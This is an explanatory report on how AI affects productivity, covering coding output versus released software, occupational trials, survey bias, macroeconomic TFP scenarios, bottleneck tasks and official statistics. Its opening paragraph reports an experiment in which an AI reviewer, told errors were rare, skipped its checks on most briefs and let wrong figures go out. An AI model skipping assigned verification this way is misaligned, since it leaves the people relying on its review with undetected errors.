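An AI reviewer can miss errors because it has been told they are rare. In a small experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer could check nine figures in each of 40 financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. It let no errors through when its instructions gave the true error rate. When they gave a rate of 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of the briefs, and 22.5% of the 40 went out with a wrong figure. The experiment tested only one reviewer model, but a company that tells its AI reviewer to trust the code could run into the same problem.

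### From lines of code to software people use

A pull request is only an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effect of AI through to finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier and tracked both for up to 30 weeks.

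The table gives output as a multiple of what it would have been without AI. A commit is a set of changes a developer saves together, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Output | Autocomplete only | Autocomplete and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3× | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 1.5× | 3.9× |
| Commits | 1.4× | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 1.1× | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.1× | 1.5× |
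| Releases | 1.1× | 1.3× |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. (The figure for releases leaves out agents that work entirely on their own, because they can't publish a release.)

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a "weak link" model. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing or testing, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At an elasticity of zero, extra code would be worthless without extra human effort to go with it. With equal weights, chosen here for illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

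Y = (½ · X⁻³ + ½ · E⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the code arriving from the previous stage, E is human effort at this one, and both start at 1. If X doubles and E stays the same, output rises 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. If that 26% then enters a second stage of the same kind, only 10% comes out.

Much of the human effort in the later stages goes into coordination. People have to agree on what to build, fit their changes together and decide when a version is ready. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer suggests making teams smaller, since small teams have less to coordinate, and moving staff to the later stages. A firm that gives every programmer an agent but keeps the same review and approval process should expect a much smaller overall gain than its programmers' individual speed-ups.

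Customers can also be a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues studied four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025, though by very different amounts. Total use of new apps in their first three months, estimated from downloads or ratings, didn't rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps found almost no audience. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them, but the data don't show which. Demirer and colleagues also cite a study by Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), which similarly found that AI tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell.

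The developers chose when to adopt AI, perhaps because they were about to start a busy project. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool that doesn't use AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. That is small compared with AI's effect on commits, but a similar bias in releases could account for much of the 30% rise in releases. The study also misses most software that companies build for their own use, which doesn't need to find an audience.

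### Other occupations

The effects outside software vary at least as much. Lijo compares AI's effects on time and quality across several published studies. In one, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), AI helped less-skilled customer-support workers resolve 30% more problems an hour, and the quality of their work improved. The most skilled workers gained little or no speed, and their quality fell slightly.

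Physicians in a study by Goh and colleagues (2025) took about two minutes longer per case with AI (interval 17 seconds to nearly four minutes), but their reasoning scores were 6.5% higher (interval 2.7% to 10.2%). Measured by time alone, this result is a loss, but the extra two minutes may well be worthwhile if the better reasoning leads to better treatment.

Consultants in a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) worked 25% faster with AI on tasks that suited it, and their work was better. The researchers also chose an ordinary-looking task that GPT-4 handled badly. On that task, consultants without AI took 38 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time, while those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo calculates that AI was worth using on this task only if the loss from a wrong answer was worth less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's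 time, which seems unlikely for most advice that clients pay for.

Today's models would probably handle that task, but workers will still meet others that look suitable for AI and aren't. Experienced workers may be better at recognising them. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024, and that all of the gain went to experienced programmers. The result in customer support was the reverse, possibly because beginners find it harder to spot bad code than to judge a suggested reply to a customer.

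### What lines of code, self-reports and company statements can show

Many of the largest claims about productivity come from people's own estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimate of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

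The speed-up from AI and the gain in value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour. Building it by hand would have taken ten hours, and the researcher wouldn't have done it. The speed-up is tenfold, but if the dashboard is only as useful as two hours of the researcher's ordinary work, the gain in value is twofold.

Even the estimates of value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and the developers in its first trial misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Surveys are better evidence of where people find AI useful than of how much more they produce.

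Work records don't rely on people's memories, but they have the same problem with the choice of tasks. METR (2026) used the coding sessions of seven of its staff to estimate time savings of 1.5-fold to 13-fold on tasks where they used AI, and treats this range as a soft upper limit on the true gain. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long the code of 41 contributors to OpenAI's Codex would have taken to write by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days produced code that would have taken an estimated 24 hours or more, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI also calls its result an upper limit.

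Companies often report lines of code as a measure of output. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimates the effect on researchers' output. If they used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output. But AI may write more lines of code for the same task. Allowing for 1.83 times as many lines, a rough figure from METR's first trial, lowers the result to about 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

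In April, Anthropic said that AI was still well short of doubling the pace of its progress. This is consistent with the figure for code, because progress also depends on computing power. Researchers who produce 2.8 times as much would speed up progress only about 1.8-fold, according to Greenblatt's formula quoted earlier.

Kwa's estimate depends on most of the extra code being useful, which the GitHub data give some reason to doubt. Lines of code there rose 17-fold. The square root of 17 is more than four, but releases rose only 1.3-fold. Kwa argues that coding and other research work can't be as hard to substitute for each other as the weak-link model implies, because at an elasticity of 0.25, Kwa's formula would require AI to make coding about 270 times as fast to explain eight times as much code. The two results could both be right if Anthropic's researchers face fewer bottlenecks than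 people who publish software. Otherwise, much of the extra code is probably worth little.

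## From single tasks to the whole economy

The argument that longer time horizons and cheaper AI will make the whole economy much more productive has five premises:

1. The time horizons of AI agents will keep growing.
2. Agents will become able to do most paid work, including work that no program can score.
3. They will do it for less than people cost.
4. Firms will reorganise to use them.
5. The tasks left to people won't hold back output.

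Any of the premises can be only partly true, and economists have a standard calculation for how much that reduces the total gain.

### The standard calculation

Under Hulten's theorem, the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) from making a task cheaper is roughly the task's share of the economy's costs multiplied by the percentage fall in its cost. TFP is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a task accounts for 1% of the economy's costs and becomes 20% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.2%.

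Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, apply the rule to AI:

TFP gain ≈ s × m × d × a.

Here s is labour's share of income, set at 60%. AI affects a share m of people's work, and people actually use it for a share d of that. The last term, a, is the natural logarithm of the factor by which AI multiplies productivity in that work. At a = 0.30, for example, the work is 1.35 times as productive, so it costs 26% less.

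In the cautious scenario for 2030, AI affects 20% of work, people use it for 20% of that, and a is 0.30. The gain is 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30, or 0.7%. In the most optimistic scenario, AI affects 50% of work, people use it for 60% of that, and a is 0.80. The gain is then 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80, or 14.4%. The exact solution is slightly lower, because the rule works best for small changes. The second gain is 20 times the first, although no input is more than three times as large.

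GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also build more capital, such as data centres. In the cautious scenario, the capital stock grows by an extra 2.3%. Capital earns 40% of income, so this adds 0.9% to the 0.7% gain in TFP, and GDP ends up 1.6% higher than without AI. In the optimistic scenario, GDP is 32% higher, and by 2030 it is growing by 15% a year.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed the model saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others felt the modest one understated what the data already show.

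### Why the estimates differ

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by less than 1% over ten years. He expected AI to affect 4.6% of work and to cut the labour cost of that work by 27%, which would reduce its total cost by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66%. In *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, Wells (2026) quotes his conclusion that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains".

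Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reached a much higher figure. Claude estimated from 100,000 conversations that the average task would have taken a professional about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI saved 80% of that time. If every American firm adopted the models of that time within ten years, labour productivity, or output per hour worked, would grow by an extra 1.8% a year and TFP by an extra 1.1%.

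Cutting the time a task takes by 80% makes the work five times as fast, so a is ln 5, or about 1.61. Growth of 1.8% a year for ten years then implies that the affected tasks make up about 11% of all work. The table lists this estimate with the others.

| Estimate | Work done with AI | Saving on that work | Total TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, ten years | 4.6% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest, by 2030 | 4% | 26% | 0.7% |
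| Korinek and colleagues, substantial, by 2030 | 12% | 36% | 3.1% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme, by 2030 | 30% | 55% | 13.4% |
| Anthropic, ten years | about 11% | 80% | about 11% |

Acemoglu's estimate and the modest scenario have almost the same inputs, but the modest scenario reaches its gain in about half the time. Anthropic's estimated gain is about 17 times Acemoglu's, mainly because Anthropic assumes a far larger saving per task, while its share of work is only 2.4 times his. The substantial scenario has nearly the same share of work as Anthropic's estimate but less than a third of the gain.

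The 80% is the weakest number in the table. Claude has no data on what users do after a conversation ends, and people probably bring it the tasks they expect it to do well. On 1,000 software tasks, Claude's time estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is good enough to rank tasks by length but doesn't confirm the size of the saving. Peter McCrory worked on both the Anthropic estimate and the 2026 paper, which starts from present-day values of a between 0.30 and 0.45, based largely on field trials. These are roughly a quarter of the earlier 1.61.

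Anthropic has also lowered its estimate of how much AI would add to labour productivity growth. In January 2026 it allowed for tasks that Claude fails, which reduced the estimate from 1.8 percentage points a year to between 1.0 and 1.2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Allowing for essential tasks that AI can't speed up reduced it again, to between 0.6 and 0.8. Even 0.6 points would be a large gain for an economy whose labour productivity has grown by about 2% a year.

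### Longer horizons and the share of work AI can do

Horizons may stop growing so fast, since developers have relied on increases in spending and reinforcement learning that they can't repeat indefinitely. That would limit the gain without eliminating it. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI affected 14% of work but people used it for only a tenth of that. If the models never improved again and people came to use them for all of that 14%, labour productivity would rise by about 0.14 × 0.35, or 5%. (This uses the middle of their three starting values for a and assumes that capital fully adjusts.)

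Larger gains require AI to affect much more work, but nobody has measured how the share of work it can do rises as task horizons grow. The 2030 values of 20%, 30% and 50% are assumptions based on people's ratings of which tasks AI could help with. Doubling the horizon could therefore add many tasks to that share or very few.

The most serious reason to doubt that the trend extends to other jobs is that much paid work isn't done at a computer. The management, professional, sales and office occupations that the paper calls cognitive employ 62% of American workers. Tasks for which people already use Claude account for 22% of working time in those jobs and 1% in all others, with tasks where Claude only assists given half weight.

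Even cognitive jobs include tasks that AI seems unable to do. Anthropic found that teachers use Claude to plan lessons but not to enforce classroom rules, and that programmers don't meaningfully use it to supervise other programmers. A home inspector can write reports faster with AI but still has to travel to the house.

How people use a model also affects what it can do. The Decoder reports that Claude's success rate in ordinary chat would fall below 50% only for tasks of around 19 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for automated use by other software. Chat users can correct the model as they go and split a job into steps. This suggests AI can help with a wider range of work, but the user has to stay involved, which reduces the time saved.

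### The cost of checking

Tokens cost much less than skilled labour for most tasks, so the main threat to the savings is the time people spend checking. The average task in Anthropic's data takes 90 minutes without AI and 18 with it. Suppose the user then spends another 36 minutes checking and fixing the result. The task now takes 54 minutes, so the saving drops from 80% to 40% and *a* from 1.61 to 0.51. If this happened on every task, the extra growth in labour productivity would be 0.6% a year instead of 1.8%.

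Randomised trials suggest that a correction of this size is realistic. Anthropic lists trials that found time savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, as well as some in which people took longer with AI. Many of those trials used older models, so today's savings may be larger.

Some tasks will stay with people even when AI could do them. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) lists checking, quality control, legal liability and the cost of fitting AI into existing systems as reasons. It assumes that AI could eventually do 60% of tasks and that firms would let it do 80% of those, so AI would do at most 48% of all tasks. A change in liability law could change the 80% figure considerably.

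### How quickly firms adopt AI

In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues cite. Because larger firms were more likely to use it, the firms that used AI accounted for 32% of employment. But a firm counts as an adopter even if it uses AI for one task a week, so Korinek and colleagues estimate that people used AI for only 10% of the work it could help with.

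Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found the same pattern of widespread but shallow use. The executives reported productivity gains and expected larger ones, but the measured gains were smaller than the gains they perceived. Most of the gains seemed to come from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. The standard calculation counts only savings on existing tasks, so it may miss some of firms' gains from AI.

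Past technologies took a long time to reach their full effect. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate banking committee, cites the economic historian Paul David, who called the shift to electric power in factories "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Many early factories replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

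AI could spread faster than electricity did, because it needs no new wiring and workers can start using it in an afternoon. Reorganising a company around it takes longer. The software company that doubled its pull requests, for example, soon ran short of reviewers. Even Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who expects the technology to keep improving very fast, told NPR that its spread through the economy "will likely be more challenging than people think" (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*, 2026).

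Slow adoption mostly delays the gain, so it matters much more in a forecast for 2030 than in one for 2045. Reorganisation could also make the eventual gain larger than the task-by-task estimate, because a firm can stop doing some tasks.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

If AI speeds up a share f of a job by a factor of k, the whole job becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

times as fast. Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI can do eight of them. However fast AI gets, the other two hours remain, so the job can never be more than five times as fast.

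| Share of the job AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 80% | 1.7× | 3.6× | 5× |
| 95% | 1.9× | 6.9× | 20× |

Jobs where AI does 50% or 80% of the work get most of the possible gain by the time AI does its share ten times as fast. After that, a better model helps mainly by taking over tasks that people still do.

The standard calculation understates this problem. Anthropic estimates that AI saves 80% of the time on 11% of work. If the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, it can produce the same output with 91% of the hours, so output per hour rises by 9.8% over the decade. The standard calculation, which uses logarithms, gives 19.5% because it assumes that people will do five times as much of any task that becomes five times cheaper. Firms will probably want more contract reviews at a fifth of the price, but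 not five times as many.

Economists describe how much demand shifts towards cheaper tasks with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero when proportions are fixed and 1 in the formula with logarithms. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, while Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 for the stages of software production. Suppose AI did all cognitive work for nothing and everyone moved into the remaining 38% of jobs. Ignoring capital, output would multiply by

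(1 / 0.38)^(1/(1 − σ)),

which is about 2.6 with fixed proportions, 3.6 at an elasticity of 0.25 and 7 at 0.5. Small gains depend little on σ, but the results for a heavily automated economy depend on it so strongly that nobody can forecast them with confidence.

Both the fivefold limit and these multiples assume that people can spend the time they save on the work that remains. A programmer can move from coding to reviewing code, but would find it much harder to become an electrician. In the extreme scenario, employment in cognitive jobs falls by more than a fifth from mid-2026 to 2030, and 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed.

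### Why the limits might fall

The share of a job that AI can't do limits how much AI can speed up the whole job, and that share changes. If AI can do 80% of a job, the job can get done at most five times as fast. At 95% the limit is 20 times as fast, and at 99% it is 100 times. If AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks, each one raises output more than the one before, so extrapolating from the early gains will underestimate the later ones.

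Physical work is the obstacle most likely to last. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) calls a task a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless people or machines do ever more of the task, or an extra unit of it becomes valuable without limit. While computing power is limited, people keep doing these tasks wherever automating them is very expensive. With unlimited computing power, the paper's argument requires at least one essential physical task that no machine can do at any cost. This claim is much stronger, and good robots could disprove it. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why their scenarios stop at 2030.

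AI could also speed up research, and economists disagree about how much that would matter. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes both sides. Jones and Tonetti argue that tasks people can't improve quickly will slow growth even if AI automates both production and research. In a model by Davidson and colleagues, growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

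Korinek and colleagues find that AI's effect on research adds little to productivity by 2030. In their model, the share of GDP spent on research doesn't depend on AI, so AI helps research only by making the economy bigger. An economy that is 5% larger has a 5% larger research budget, which raises TFP growth from 1% a year to at most 1.05%. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would be without AI.

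This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions about research. In the model, faster AI research does not lead to better AI, although METR's assessment suggests that it already does at Anthropic. Such progress would first increase the amount of work AI can do and the savings on that work, both of which the model takes as given. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound, and more than one of their reviewers thought it might be too low.

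In the paper's equation, the stock of ideas grows in the long run about 0.35 times as fast as the resources that go into research. Doubling those resources once would eventually raise the stock by 27%, over several decades, so the larger claims require repeated doublings. If AI doubled the resources every five years, ideas would grow by about 5% a year, compared with 1.67% in the paper's model economy without AI. Cheaper thinking alone probably couldn't sustain those doublings for long, because many experiments, such as drug trials, take a fixed amount of time.

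### The official productivity figures

Labour productivity in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on aggregate productivity still appears small. Their analysis dates mostly from June. They think the recent pickup in productivity mostly reflects developments that began before generative AI spread, but they expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

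The mid-2026 values in Korinek and colleagues' paper imply that people do 1.4% of all work with AI. By the standard calculation, that would have raised labour productivity by a total of 0.4 to 0.6%. Faster growth since 2019 has raised productivity almost 5% above the earlier trend, so AI could explain only about a tenth of that gain.

An effect that small is hard to detect in these statistics, because a single revision can be as large. Spread over two years, the effect is between 0.2 and 0.3 points a year. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its figure for average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, partly because people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it first estimated.

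The national accounts don't help much either, because they have no separate entry for AI. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) had to estimate its effect indirectly from industry data. They find that AI raises productivity in their main model, but the result is less robust in an alternative version.

Canada's figures show no comparable surge, though they are a year older. Global News' *Productivity and hourly wages see small bump amid economic worries* (2025) reports that labour productivity there rose 0.9% in the third quarter of 2025 after falling 1% in the second. That left it slightly below its level at the start of the year. Canadians have access to the same AI models as Americans, so the difference is another reason not to credit AI with the American pickup. But Canada was also in a trade war, and two quarters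 are too few to conclude much from.

### Investment and total spending

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because building a data centre counts as output. Carollo and colleagues report that investment in data centres and their equipment has climbed sharply. It has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to raise overall inflation.

The long-run gain depends partly on how easily firms can build more of this equipment. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher by 2030 if a 1% rise in the return on capital leads to 3% more capital. If it leads to only 1% more, because chips or power plants are scarce, GDP is 21% higher. In that case, average wages are 9% lower than without AI, instead of 10% higher, because owners of the scarce capital collect more of the gain.

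Customers may spend more on AI when its price falls. Suppose a company would pay an agent up to $100 each for 1,000 jobs and up to $20 each for another 10,000. At $50 per job, it uses the agent only for the first 1,000 and spends $50,000. If the price drops by 80%, to $10, it uses the agent for all 11,000 jobs and spends $110,000, more than twice as much as before.

The company's benefit after paying for the agent also rises, from $50,000 to $190,000. The new jobs account for $100,000 of that increase, and the company saves the other $40,000 on jobs the agent was already doing. We couldn't tell how large the benefit is from the rise in spending alone. If the new jobs were worth only $11 each, the company would still spend $110,000, but its benefit would be $100,000.
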